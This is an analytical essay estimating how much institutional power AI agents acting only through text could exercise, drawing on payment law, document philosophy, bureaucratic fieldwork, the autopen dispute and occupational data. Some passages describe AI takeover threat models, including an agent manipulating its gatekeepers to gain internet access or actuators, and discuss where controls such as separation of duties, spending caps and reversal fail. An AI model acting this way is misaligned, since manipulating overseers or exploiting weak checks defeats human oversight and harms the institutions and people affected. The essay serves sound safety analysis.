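# How Much Institutional Power Can Be Exercised Through Text, and What That Means for AI Agents

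## What the question asks

Institutional power is the ability of a firm, court, ministry or utility to decide what happens to people and things, such as who gets paid, who may build and which valve opens. Institutions exercise much of it in writing. Officials issue orders and permits, clerks fill in forms, treasurers send payment instructions, and engineers type commands that machines carry out. AI systems built on language models can read and write all of this, and companies have begun to give them accounts that let them do so. The question is how much of what institutions do is within reach of an agent that can only read and write, and how much of that the agent could change before anyone stopped it. Nobody has measured this directly, so we have to estimate it from its parts.

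### How a supplier gets paid

Suppose a water company needs ten new pumps. A site manager mentions to a colleague in purchasing that the old ones are failing. The colleague emails a few suppliers, agrees a price with one and sends it a purchase order. When the pumps arrive, a storekeeper counts them and fills in a receiving record. The supplier sends an invoice. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, compares quantities and prices across the purchase order, the receiving record and the invoice. Accountants call this the three-way match, and the *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021) from the Washington State Auditor's Office describes it as standard practice. A manager approves the invoice, and the treasury sends the bank a payment order. Public bodies work in much the same way. The DC government's *Accounts Payable Process Flow*, for example, runs from a valid contract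 through receipt, invoice and approval to a treasury payment.

Nearly every stage leaves writing behind, but most of that writing changes nothing by itself. The emails contain the haggling, the receiving record lists what is in the warehouse, and the invoice is a claim for payment. The purchase order does more, because once the supplier accepts it, the company owes money for pumps that match it. The payment order does even more. The New York State Senate's *Payment Order-Definitions*, part of the state's commercial code, defines it as an instruction to a bank to pay a fixed or determinable sum to a beneficiary, with no condition except the time of payment. Under the New York State Senate's *Payment by Originator to Beneficiary; Discharge of Underlying Obligation* (2014), the company has paid its supplier once the supplier's bank accepts such an order, and with a few exceptions this ends the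 debt just as handing over the money would.

*Operative text* is writing that makes a change simply by being issued, as these two orders do. (The philosopher Barry Smith uses a wider term, document acts, for what people bring about with documents.) The manager's approval is harder to classify because it changes nobody's finances outside the company, yet the treasury will not pay without it. Anyone who can write approvals can therefore trigger payments.

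A *consequential action* is an act that changes someone's money, rights, duties, liberty or safety, or the state of a machine that others depend on. Paying the supplier and installing the pumps are both consequential actions, but the installation requires physical work by fitters. A *text interface* is any channel through which an institution accepts writing as input. The pump purchase goes through the supplier's inbox, the purchasing system and the bank's payment channel, which are all text interfaces.

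The bank cannot see the treasurer, so it relies on a *credential*, meaning whatever marks a sender as entitled to act, such as a password, a signature, an account, a licence or an office. A sender can have a credential without having authority, and the law of payments sometimes treats the order as valid anyway. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026), a bank and its customer may agree on a security procedure for checking orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, an order that passes counts as the customer's own "whether or not authorized", subject to exceptions elsewhere in the code. A thief or a piece of software with the right login can therefore bind the company.

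Credentials differ greatly in *leverage*, which is how much an agent can change with a given amount of access and effort. An accounts clerk's login lets someone enter invoices one at a time. The right to edit the list of approved suppliers is far more useful to a thief, because changing a supplier's bank account number diverts every later payment meant for that supplier. That is presumably why the Washington State Auditor's Office tells local governments to assign the two jobs to different people.

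The *threat surface* is the set of all points at which harmful text can enter. Agents can send such text to institutions, such as a false invoice, a forged approval, or a command to a pump, and other people can send it to agents. The same guide warns clerks that fraudsters will email them to try to redirect payments, and advises them to check with the requester using contact details already on file. An agent assigned to the clerk's inbox will receive those emails too.

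### Where the question comes from

AI safety researchers came to this subject by asking how dangerous an AI would be if it had no access to machinery. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) traces the discussion to a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on an "Oracle AI", a system that runs on a single computer and acts only by answering questions. Armstrong's group concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues were less worried and thought that systems which only speak or recommend had relatively little potential to cause harm.

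Kenton and colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind, set out to challenge that view, though they shared part of it. They distinguished language agents, which can produce only natural-language text, from delegate agents, which act in the world on a person's behalf, often physically. They argued that confinement to text restricts an agent's ability to take control of its surroundings and arguably makes it safer. They added that the distinction could become unclear, since an engineer might connect the text output to physical equipment. They also warned that an agent might manipulate its human gatekeepers into giving it unrestricted use of the internet, or actuators, the devices a machine uses to move things. They defined manipulation broadly, to include any message to which a person responds in a way that benefits the agent because the message bypassed their reasoning, left them in a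 faulty state of mind, or put them under pressure.

This picture includes an assumption about the reader that has aged. Kenton and colleagues described agents that act "through text communication with a human", so a person would read the words and decide whether to act on them. In the pump purchase, the last reader may well be a bank's computer, which checks the order against the security procedure and pays.

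Meanwhile, developers have given agents much of what people once thought agents would need manipulation to get. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Chan, Wei and colleagues, defines AI agents as systems that plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying things online. These agents commonly act by sending commands to tools, including interfaces that let one program instruct another.

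Agents then gained rights to spend money. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services automatically. Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026) explains that a developer puts digital dollars in an agent's wallet and the agent spends them as it works, without asking a person to approve each purchase. In June 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with Visa, as Hale reported in *OpenAI agents will soon be able to make Visa payments for you* (2026). Roberts's *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026) reports that by October Mastercard had a tool that let mass-market personal agents, such as Meta's Muse, pay retailers and government services, including parking tickets. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes agents also taking over the task of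 making payments between businesses, while the card networks compete to control who gives an AI permission to pay.

*Language agent* therefore needs a wider meaning than it had in 2021. Here it means an AI system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps by reading and writing text, including commands and form entries. This is still narrower than the technology, since current systems also speak, listen and interpret images. Speech can be operative too. The Minnesota Legislature's *Payment Order-Definitions* covers instructions given "orally or in a record", so a treasurer can order a payment by telephone, and an agent with a voice could try the same. An estimate for text alone is thus a lower bound on the institutional power such systems can exercise. Whether an AI without a body could go on to take power outright is a further dispute.

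### The estimate in four steps

The estimate starts with all the consequential actions of an institution, or a whole economy, over some period. It then removes, in steps, those a text-only agent could not complete. The percentages below are invented and only show the arithmetic on 1,000 actions.

| What must be true of the action | Example of what drops out | Invented share kept | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
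| Text makes it effective | Fitters install a pump | 60% | 600 |
| It needs no bodily or physical step | A signatory must appear in person | 75% | 450 |
| The agent can reach it with the accounts it has | The order needs the treasurer's login | 20% | 90 |
| It takes effect before someone checks or reverses it | An approver rejects the invoice | One third | 30 |

Sixty percent of these actions take effect through text, but the agent can complete only 3%. Quoting the 60% as the agent's power would overstate it twentyfold. The 3% can also mislead, because it depends on access rules that an institution can change in an afternoon. If the company gave its agent accounts covering four fifths of the eligible actions instead of one fifth, and nothing else changed, the agent could complete 12%.

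Each removal is harder to judge than it appears in the table. Counting pumps is a physical step, for example, but the clerk who pays for them sees only a receiving record, and the bank does not see even that. If an agent can write the record, requiring a physical count protects the company only when someone goes to the warehouse and checks.

Accounts raise a different difficulty because institutions deliberately divide access among employees. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* forbids giving one employee the power to issue a purchase order, match the receiving evidence, match the invoice and authorize the payment. The Washington State Auditor's Office also advises against circulating the list of approvers and their dollar limits, since it would help a forger. An agent with one clerk's login inherits the clerk's limits. But the rule relies on different people exercising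 separate judgment, so a company that put copies of one model in all four roles would lose much of the protection the separate logins were meant to provide. A company can also grant narrow spending rights, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) recommends.

Checks can come before or after an action takes effect, and people or software can do them. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers want to make the final click themselves. Amazon's cloud division lets developers set a budget and an expiry time for an agent's payment session, and its system compares each proposed payment with the budget before signing it, according to *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (EconoTimes, 2026). A budget limits the loss but does not establish that the purchase was sensible. Similarly, an approver who signs everything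 does not reduce the count, so the last row of the table should credit only checks that would catch the action.

Reversal is often more limited than people expect. Under the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), a sender can cancel an order if the bank receives notice in time to act before accepting it. After acceptance, the sender needs the bank's agreement or a rule of the transfer system that allows cancellation. Once the supplier's bank has accepted, agreement is enough only if the order was unauthorized or if, by mistake, it duplicated an earlier order, paid someone with no right to the money, or paid too much. The bank may then recover from the recipient only what the law of mistake and restitution allows. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", mechanisms for voiding or undoing an agent's actions, which would have to overcome these limits once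 money has changed hands.

### Acts, hours, money or harm

Multiplying the four percentages gives a meaningful result only if each one applies to the actions left after the previous row and all of them use the same unit. Multiplying a share of payments by a share of working hours, for example, gives a meaningless number. Even when the unit is consistent, the choice of unit matters a great deal, as an invented month at the water company shows.

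| Kind of action | Number | Staff hours | Money | Worst plausible harm of one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payments, by written order | 950 | 95 | $1.9 million | A few thousand dollars lost |
| Repairs by crews on site | 49 | 1,900 | $0.4 million | A worker injured |
| Written command changing the disinfectant dose | 1 | Minutes | None | A town made ill |

Text makes 95% of the actions effective and moves 83% of the money, but takes up about 5% of the hours. Nearly all the potential harm comes from the one dosing command, which is a thousandth of the actions and does not appear in the accounts. All of these answers are correct. A bank's auditor might want the share of money, an economist studying jobs might want the share of hours, and somebody worried about sabotage would care mostly about potential harm, which unfortunately nobody records.

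Payments by agents already show the problem, because they are numerous but small. The blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on one network, Base, by the third quarter of 2026, and Grigera Naón reports that over 87% of them were for less than ten cents. Shengchen Ling and colleagues, whose paper EconoTimes summarizes, valued a similar number of settlements, about 136.7 million between September 2025 and June 2026, at $44.1 million in total. The average settlement was therefore 32 cents, and a single large industrial invoice could exceed the total.

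The count of acts is doubtful. Ling and colleagues classified 21% of the settlements as fictitious and another 64% as transfers among wallets that their analysis linked to one another, although such transfers may have had honest business reasons. They could trace only about $188,000 to services in an advertised catalogue. Services outside the catalogue would raise that figure, and the researchers put the upper limit for independent activity at about $20.3 million. Real commerce could therefore account for anywhere from under half a percent to nearly half of the total value.

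How to weight actions by harm also depends on whether the harm is accidental or deliberate. Shares of acts, hours and money describe what an institution ordinarily does, and an agent that makes random mistakes will spread them over its work in roughly those proportions. An agent pursuing harm, or a person directing one, would look for the dosing command. The average over a thousand actions then matters much less than whether the worst of them is among the thirty the agent can carry out.

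## Document studies: how writing gains official force and when it fails

The first step of the estimate is to determine whether text makes an action effective, which depends on more than the wording. A payment order from the treasurer moves money, but the same words from a stranger with no account do not. Philosophers have tried to list the other conditions that must hold for the words to work. Anthropologists have watched how officials use documents in government offices, and found the practice much messier than those lists.

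### From speech to documents

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people sometimes speak to do something rather than to describe something. If the right person says "I name this ship" at a launch, the ship has a name. Such an utterance is neither true nor false, but it misfires unless there is an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, the people and circumstances suit that procedure, and everyone carries it out correctly and completely. For example, a passer-by who smashes a bottle against the hull does not name the ship.

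Austin's remaining conditions concern sincerity. Participants should have the thoughts and intentions that the procedure assumes, and should behave accordingly afterwards. Someone who breaks these conditions abuses the procedure, but the act still happens. A borrower who promises to repay while planning to flee has still promised. On Austin's account, then, a language agent's writing would not be void merely because the agent may not mean it, but it would be void if the agent were not a proper party to the procedure.

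Austin also thought that a speaker must secure *uptake*, meaning that the hearer understands the words and the kind of act they perform. Institutions need more than understanding, because a bank clerk can understand a forged payment order and still refuse it. Uptake here means that the people or machines who must act on a text accept it as valid.

John Searle, who studied under Austin at Oxford, built a theory of society on declarations, the class of these acts in which a speaker brings something about by representing it as so. A chair, for example, adjourns a meeting by announcing that it is adjourned. The result is an institutional fact. A banknote counts as money, and a particular woman as a judge, because people collectively accept that status in that setting. The status carries rights and duties, which would vanish if everyone stopped recognising it.

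Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, thought this account neglected documents. In *Document Acts* (2014), he argues that a speech act is an event that ends when the speaker finishes and survives only in people's memories, whereas a document is an object that lasts. It can be used far from the people who wrote it and after their deaths, and different people can sign, amend, register or cancel it at different times. They can also attach it to other documents, until the collection records a web of debts and duties among people who have never met. Austin's conditions still apply, since the person who fills in a form needs the authority to do so. But documents also involve witnesses, notaries and registrars, and the act can fail at each of these additional roles.

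Smith was mostly interested in documents with legal or institutional powers. Furner (2019), in *The Ontology of Documents, Revisited*, argues that all documents help to create social reality, including those that contain no declaration. If that is right, operative text is less distinct from other writing than the pump purchase suggested. The storekeeper's receiving record contains no declaration, yet the supplier does not get paid without it. The timing still differs, because a notice of dismissal ends a job when it takes effect, whereas a receiving record changes nobody's position until a clerk relies on it.

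### A house as collateral

Smith took his main example from the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, whose book *The Mystery of Capital* (2000) attributes the wealth of Western countries largely to their property records. Suppose a woman owns a house and wants to borrow money to open a shop. She brings the bank her title deed, which records who owns the plot and where it lies. She signs a loan agreement, which creates a duty to repay, and a mortgage, which gives the bank a claim on the house if she does not. The bank registers the mortgage so that prospective buyers of the house will find the claim. Together, these documents let her use the house's value to fund the shop without physically changing the house.

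The example depends on the features that separate documents from speech. The mortgage lasts, so the bank's claim survives if the owner dies. Officials can alter the register, so they can remove the claim when the loan is paid. Documents can also be combined, so the bank can pool this mortgage with thousands of others and sell investors a share of the repayments. Smith points to a chart of one such complex arrangement of trusts, loan packages, assignments and filings. An error in one document can affect everyone whose claim depends on it. If the deed describes the wrong plot, or the owner's brother signed in her place, investors several steps away own a piece of a claim that may be worthless, and they can't discover this from their own papers.

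Smith and Searle disagree about what these investors own. Searle holds that the universe consists entirely of physical particles, and in 2010 he called entities such as corporations "products of massive fantasy". Smith replies that nobody could describe the pooling of mortgages only in terms of people and their states of mind. He thinks a mortgage is real and has a history, though it has no physical parts. He agrees with Searle that it depends on people, but adds that it also depends on documents, because no one could keep such arrangements in memory.

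One mortgage can illustrate de Soto's larger historical claim, that such paperwork made the West rich, but can't prove it. His fieldwork in Tanzania is more useful here. He and his co-workers found many thousands of papers that poor people had drawn up outside the law to establish property, obtain credit and organise businesses. No state registry backed these papers. They worked because the people nearby honoured them, and a bank in another city would presumably have been less willing to accept them.

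Even in Europe, people did not always trust writing this way. Smith cites the historian Michael Clanchy, who found that the meaning of "to record" changed in thirteenth-century England from bearing oral witness to producing a document. By 1300, hundreds of thousands of charters gave English peasants title to land.

### Why offices write things down

The sociologist Max Weber put documents at the centre of government. He wrote that the management of the modern office "is based upon written documents", meaning the files, and that the files, equipment and officials together make up a bureau. The anthropologist Matthew Hull remarks in *Documents and Bureaucracy* (2012) that scholars quote this passage so often partly because Weber wrote little more on the subject. Weber saw bureaucracy as rule through knowledge. Files let officials record fixed statements about people and property, and act on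 those statements years later.

The English East India Company had gone further three centuries earlier. *Government of Paper* (Hull 2012), a book on paperwork in Pakistan, describes the standing orders that the company wrote in 1621. Under these rules, an action counted as the company's only if a document linked it to the company. If an employee paid out cash without a warrant, the payment did not count as the company's, and the employee had to refund the money. If goods changed hands without a receipt, the company still counted them as in its possession. Each document also needed a second one, written by a different person, to confirm it, much as an accounts clerk now checks an invoice against a receiving record.

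In theory, every action the company took required text, but text alone was enough for far fewer. Ships' cooks, for example, had to produce accounts and receipts, but they also had to cook. The two are easy to confuse in a survey of paperwork, and only actions that text alone could complete belong in the first row of the estimate.

The company's later history shows how much power the right to issue a single form can carry. In 1717 it persuaded the Mughal emperor to let it write customs passes for its own goods, which were already exempt from duty when bound for export. The emperor probably regarded this as a change of procedure. Company officials soon issued passes for their private trade and sold others to Asian merchants, and the government of Bengal lost the revenue. The passes worked as long as customs officers honoured them, but when the ruler of Bengal objected, the company settled the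 dispute by force, defeating him at the Battle of Plassey in 1757.

### Files in Islamabad

Hull did fieldwork in Islamabad between 1996 and 1998, mainly at the Capital Development Authority, which plans and regulates Pakistan's capital. He read hundreds of files and watched officials use them. *The file* (Hull, 2003) is the most detailed test of Weber's picture among these studies, and it confirms part of that picture but reverses another part.

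A case begins when a letter arrives. The most senior officer of the division writes, initials and dates a brief note on it, then marks the letter to an immediate subordinate. It passes down one rank at a time to a junior officer, such as a town planner, whose assistant places it on a file. The planner summarises the facts and suggests a decision. The file goes up until someone approves the suggestion, comes down so that the planner can draft a reply, goes up again for approval of the draft, and comes down again for the final copy. Every file makes at least three trips through the hierarchy, and a controversial one makes more. Officials do not consider papers that are not on the file when they make the decision.

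The rules behind this system treat writing as action. Officials are supposed to command, approve and inform in writing, and to sign so that it is clear who did what. Hull found that they used the same procedures to keep actions from being attributed to any particular person. They had reason to avoid responsibility, because new governments purged officials who had ties to the old ones and investigations were almost always under way. One official told Hull that files are "timebombs," and a note could hurt its author decades later.

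Officials found ingenious ways to avoid blame for what they wrote and signed. They ranked signatures by how much each committed the signer, from a full typed name with signature and stamp down to small initials, which were the most common. They wrote that "we may regret" a request, which left the decision to refuse it to whoever signed next. Some senior officers had their notes typed and signed them without reading them, so that they could blame the typist for anything awkward. In one file from 1982, a town planner, an assistant and a surveyor took more than seven weeks to produce five entries, nearly all instructions to discuss the matter or confirmations that they had.

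So the files recorded who had written what, as Weber's picture requires, but as the names accumulated, responsibility became harder to assign. The estimate's last step has to allow for this, because an approver who initials a page only because nine colleagues already have adds a name to the record without providing a further check on the action.

In one land compensation fraud, several well-placed officials and a surveyor produced thousands of false documents attesting that the authority had measured and demolished hundreds of houses on land it had taken over. The supposed owners of these nonexistent houses stood to collect the equivalent of millions of dollars. When an inquiry confronted the officials and the surveyor with the papers, they all denied signing them, and their denial was hard to dismiss because a known ring specialised in forging that department's signatures. The authority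 went to court and lost. Many other officials had signed the papers as they circulated, and those signatures were enough to keep the claims alive.

Others took advantage of how files moved. The head of a department handling disputed land estimated that brokers, owners and village leaders physically held 95% of the relevant files. They removed pages with objections and returned the files once they had arranged a favourable reception. One senior official with a reputation for honesty complained that irregular cases reached him only after everyone else had signed. He could still refuse, but as the only one refusing, he would be the one who looked suspicious.

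Writing could also fail through neglect. Hull found dozens of housing files in which the last entry described a breach of the building code. Someone had inspected the house and recorded the violation, but the file had gone back to the record room without an order, so the finding had no effect even though it was official and presumably accurate.

In the hundreds of files Hull examined, no officer had opened one on their own directorate's initiative. Officials often heard about problems in conversation, but they waited for a petition or letter before acting. Anyone who could send a plausible letter could therefore start the process, but getting it completed was harder, and clients without influence often had to pay. Hull ties much of this behaviour to the insecurity of Pakistani officials in that period, so it may not be typical of bureaucracies in other countries or periods.

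### Stamps, brackets and bytes

Other researchers have found that readers look for different things before they accept a text. Annelise Riles followed the negotiation of documents for the 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing, where delegates put square brackets around wording they had not agreed on and then worked to remove them. According to Hull's review, she found that negotiators judged a document by whether it satisfied "the aesthetics of logic and language", meaning that its parts fitted the pattern such texts follow, rather than by whether it conveyed what they wanted. Language models are very good at matching such patterns, so an agent could probably draft text that delegates would accept. But the delegates' acceptance settled only the wording. The Beijing platform did not bind governments, and each state then decided what to do about it.

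Even in everyday office work, an accurate record can fail because it takes the wrong form. The review describes a supervisor who accused a subordinate of cheating for documenting a meeting irregularly, even though the supervisor must have known the subordinate had attended. Documents can also work without being accurate. New rules on offshore companies required documents about the people setting them up. Bill Maurer found that these documents worked by showing that someone had taken reasonable steps to check identities, whether or not the identifications were correct.

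Kregg Hetherington studied land documents in Paraguay, paying attention to their signatures and stamps, which pointed to social networks. An informed reader could tell from a land paper both what was claimed and which people and offices backed the claim. An AI agent that wrote the same text without those connections would produce a weaker document.

The file on one house in Islamabad shows how much personal dealing can lie behind official text. Ahmed, a driver whom Hull met there, kept his own copy of the government's file on his house. He had paid an agent 5,000 rupees to obtain the land transfer certificate and avoid an official fee of 8,400. A friend from his own ethnic group had helped with another certificate, and even getting the surveyor to turn up had been an achievement. The last page was a completion certificate, which he had negotiated with a city inspector. It is operative text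 because it made it legal for him to live in the house. A text-only agent could have filled in the forms, but it could not have built the house or shown the surveyor the plot.

Computerized records must be readable by software as well as by people, and this can change the categories they use. When the Indian state of Karnataka introduced an electronic land register, officials reduced more than 1,500 customary forms of land tenure to 256. Hull, drawing on work by Solomon Benjamin and colleagues, suspects that the designers wanted to store the type of tenure in one byte, which can hold 256 values. If so, a choice about storage was enough to abolish most of the region's categories of landholding, without any legislator having to write that down as a policy.

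Pakistan's identity cards are a second case. In *Interview with Matthew Hull*, Hull explains that citizens used to show their card to an officer, who read it and looked at the photograph. Under the newer system, the officer runs the card through a machine that checks whether a database lists it as valid. A person whose card fails cannot pass a checkpoint between cities or use a bank, and the officials at the counter may not know why. Hull expected such systems to be more rigid than paper. A senior officer could once solve a problem by writing and signing a note, but a computer accepts an exception only if its designers have built in an override and somebody has the password. Since a request takes effect only if the program accepts it, persuasive writing doesn't help an AI agent there, but an account with the right permissions helps a great deal.

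### Does the force lie in the paper or in the people?

Hull writes in his review that anthropologists have concluded that documents help make the rules, the decisions and even the organizations that use them as tools. The anarchist Mikhail Bakunin held a rougher version of this view, and thought the French Revolution failed because the revolutionaries eliminated people instead of records. Weber considered that naive, arguing that officials' settled habit of following rules would survive even if somebody burned the files.

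Chester Barnard, who ran a telephone company in New Jersey, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. That person must understand the order, believe that it fits the organization's purpose and their own interests, and be able to carry it out. Most orders, however, fall within what Barnard called a zone of indifference, where employees comply without asking whether they should.

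Good evidence for Barnard's view comes from Jean-Pierre Olivier de Sardan's interviews with heads of department in Niger's civil service, which Hoag and Hull (2017) describe in *A Review of the Anthropological Literature on the Civil Service*. The department heads had formal authority over their staff but felt unable to discipline them, because a well-connected employee could have the boss transferred to a worse post. A written reprimand would have been valid but would have had no effect. The Tanzanian papers, by contrast, worked despite having no legal standing.

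In the Islamabad fraud, the compensation documents remained valid because judges accepted them, even though the authority's own leaders had stopped accepting them and challenged them in court. The power to accept or reject the documents had moved from the authority to the court, so the authority's opinion no longer mattered.

Barnard's account of what finally gives a text its force is the stronger one, because paper that everyone ignores does nothing. But it doesn't fully explain whose acceptance counts or how hard it is to refuse, and documents do much to determine both. A signed file puts the burden on the person who objects, as the honest official in Islamabad discovered. In Smith's example, a mortgage does the same to a house buyer who would prefer to ignore the bank's claim. Hull concedes much of this in his interview, where he says that Weber was right about norms and describes his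 focus on documents as a method for seeing how much of an organization's story they can explain by themselves.

An agent that can only write has most of its opportunity in the zone of indifference. Its texts will have the greatest effect where readers comply out of habit or where programmers decided years ago what a machine would accept, and the least where a reader has a reason to object and enough standing to do so safely.

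### The president's autopen

A dispute over American presidential signatures tests these ideas because it separates the signer's hand, the decision to sign and the acceptance of the document. An autopen is a machine that holds a pen and reproduces a person's signature. Hull notes that a signature is supposed to work because a particular person's hand made the mark. The seals of Chinese imperial officials depended instead on control of the object that made the image. Smith's *The Ontology of Documents* raises a related problem about digital documents, which can contain a picture of a signature that the signer's hand did not directly produce. An autopen signature is in real ink, but it works like a seal because anyone who controls the machine can apply it.

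Under Article I of the US Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". *Exercising the Pocket Veto* (1934), a memorandum for the White House executive clerk, advised that presidents must strictly follow the constitutional method of approving and rejecting bills, because they are then acting as part of the lawmaking power. The memorandum concerned how a president rejects a bill and did not address signing by autopen.

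The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, took a looser view of signing in 2002. It concluded that George W. Bush could direct an aide to put his signature on a congressional resolution, because "sign" can include causing a bill to bear the president's signature, according to a summary in the Knight Institute's *Signing of H.J. Res. 124*. The office elaborated in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* in July 2005. It found that lawyers at the time the Constitution was written understood that people could sign a document by directing someone else to put their signature on it. An aide could therefore sign for the president, for example with an autopen.

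The Office of Legal Counsel said the president could delegate the physical act of signing a bill, but stressed that it was not suggesting he could delegate the decision to approve it. On this reading, the president must authorise the signature but doesn't have to write it himself.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does "Sign" Mean?* noted in 2011 that Barack Obama planned to rely on the opinion to have his signature affixed to a bill while he was abroad. Blackman (2011), in *In sum, the President's use of the auto-pen*, pointed to an article arguing that nobody, human or machine, may sign a bill for the president outside the president's presence. This stricter rule has a practical benefit, because a witness in the room can see the president give the instruction. The executive branch's own lawyers had written the opposing opinions, and no court had endorsed them.

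The permission also covered only signing. When the Office of Legal Counsel (2011) considered whether bills could be sent electronically, its lawyers explained that they had relied on the common-law meaning of "sign". They knew of no similar history for "presented" and "return", the words that govern how a bill is sent between Congress and the president, so they had to analyse those steps separately.

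Near the end of his term, Joe Biden granted clemency to thousands of people, mostly by autopen, though he signed the pardon of his son Hunter by hand. On 2 December 2025, President Trump declared Biden's autopen orders invalid. According to *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?* (Green, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to Biden, Trump did so because there was no evidence that Biden had ordered them, such as recordings, decision logs or sworn witness statements. Biden had told *The New York Times* in July 2025 that he made the decisions himself and that his staff used the machine because there were so many names.

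The clemency power comes from a clause in Article II of the Constitution that does not mention signing, so the 2005 opinion about bills does not settle the matter. Its distinction between the signature and the decision is still the natural one to apply, and both sides apply it. Hardly anyone's case depends on who physically signed the grants. Biden's defenders say that he authorised them, and the complaint Green describes is that nobody can show he did.

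Determining what counts as the president's decision is harder. The *Times* reported that for large groups, Biden approved the criteria without reviewing each name. A president can grant clemency to a class of people, as Jimmy Carter did for Vietnam draft evaders in 1977. But if staff turn the criteria into a list and the autopen signs that list, the operative text includes their judgment about who qualifies. The same problem would be more serious if software compiled the list.

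Few people have acted on President Trump's declaration, and the grants signed by machine still protect the people named in them. Green, who believes the pardons are unconstitutional, complained in June 2026 that the authorities had re-arrested none of those released and that no court had ruled on the matter. A prosecutor could still bring a test case, and a court might side with Trump. Until then, the grants stand because the officials who would have to undo them have not done so, which is roughly what Barnard would have predicted.

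*Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reports on internal emails showing that Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct some of Biden's clemency grants, which had bypassed the usual vetting by the Office of the Pardon Attorney. Because the grants were signed, officials had to carry them out even when they were unsure what the grants required.

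Lawyers and politicians say that authorisation is what counts. But a prison official who receives a clemency warrant sees only a signature and which office sent it, not the president's decision. Someone with access to the signing machine and the usual channel could probably get officials to act on a warrant before anyone questioned its authority, and prisoners might already have been released by then. Good records of the decision, or a telephone call to check, would settle such questions faster. Electronic signature laws extend the problem to ordinary business, where a click can have the same legal force as a handwritten signature.

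### What the fieldwork cannot count

None of these studies can provide a percentage for the first row of the estimate. Hull reports dozens of abandoned housing files but no total, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The figure of 95% for files in private hands is one official's guess about one department. Anthropologists study offices they can get access to, and they write about revealing cases, which tend to be disputes and frauds. The estimate would also need to count routine cases, such as permits that clerks approved without incident.

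The choice of offices also biases the research. Hoag and Hull point out that most in-depth fieldwork has focused on officials who serve the public directly and neglected those in the middle and at the top. This is a serious gap because the importance of writing seems to vary with rank. Hull suggests in an interview that documents matter most in the middle of a hierarchy. A crane operator on a government site rarely sees one, while the most senior people settle matters in conversation and then their subordinates meet, draw up the papers and bring them back to be signed. Someone counting signed orders would attribute these decisions to text, even though they were made by talking. A researcher who works from the files will also miss deals that fell through or were never written down.

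## Occupational data: how much work could be done through text

Labour economists, unlike the anthropologists, have percentages, although they measure work rather than consequential actions. Since 2020, several groups have estimated how much of their work Americans could do from home or hand to a language model. Their estimates range from 13% to more than half, even though nearly all the groups started from the same list of tasks. Most of the variation comes from what each group counted and which criteria a task had to meet.

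### From a list of tasks to a score

The list is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It divides American work into 18,796 tasks across about 900 occupations, or roughly twenty each. O\*NET's *Loan Officers*, for instance, lists about thirty tasks, including meeting applicants, analysing their finances and approving loans "within specified limits". The database also includes survey answers from people who do the jobs, such as how often they use email and how much their decisions affect others.

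Researchers use the list to measure *task exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that a language model could speed up or perform. They score each task from 0 to 1 and average the scores over the occupation, usually giving more weight to tasks that take more time. The standard scale comes from the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model on its own could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It scores 0.5 if the model would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images to do this, and 0 if even that would not be enough.

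A loan officer's score might work out as follows. The tasks come from the database, but the hours and scores are invented.

| Task | Share of working time | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting applicants | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Analysing applicants' finances, using the bank's own records | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Writing to customers who are behind on payments | 18% | 1 | 0.18 |
| Approving loans | 2% | 0.5 | 0.01 |

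The officer's exposure is 0.34. This does not mean that a model could do a third of the job, because even a task with a score of 1 may still take the officer half the original time. The total is also a very poor guide to lending, because approving loans, the only one of the four tasks that commits the bank's money, adds just 0.01 to it.

### Jobs that people could do from home

The best-known estimate predates language models that could do office work. During the pandemic, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated how many jobs people could do entirely at home. They used the survey answers in the database to rule out jobs in which, for example, the average worker used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week, or most workers were outdoors every day. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, reports their result as 37% of US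 jobs, which paid about 46% of wages.

To study automation, Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each task in the database by whether someone could do it with only a computer and an internet connection, then checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of tasks as doable this way. But all five of the most important tasks met this standard in only about 13% of occupations, and the top three did in 18%.

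Three differences may help explain why that 13% is so far below Dingel and Neiman's 37%. Epoch AI suggests that during the pandemic people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person, such as doctor's appointments. Dingel and Neiman also counted jobs, so larger occupations weighed more, whereas Epoch AI counted each occupation once. Finally, Epoch AI required all five of an occupation's top tasks to pass, so a single task that needs a site visit disqualifies the whole occupation.

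If remote tasks were scattered at random across occupations, the chance that an occupation's top five tasks were all remote would be 0.34 to the fifth power, or about half a percent. The actual figure is 13%, so remote tasks must cluster in certain occupations. A text-only agent could therefore follow a piece of business through many steps in an insurance office, but on a building site it would repeatedly reach steps that require physical work.

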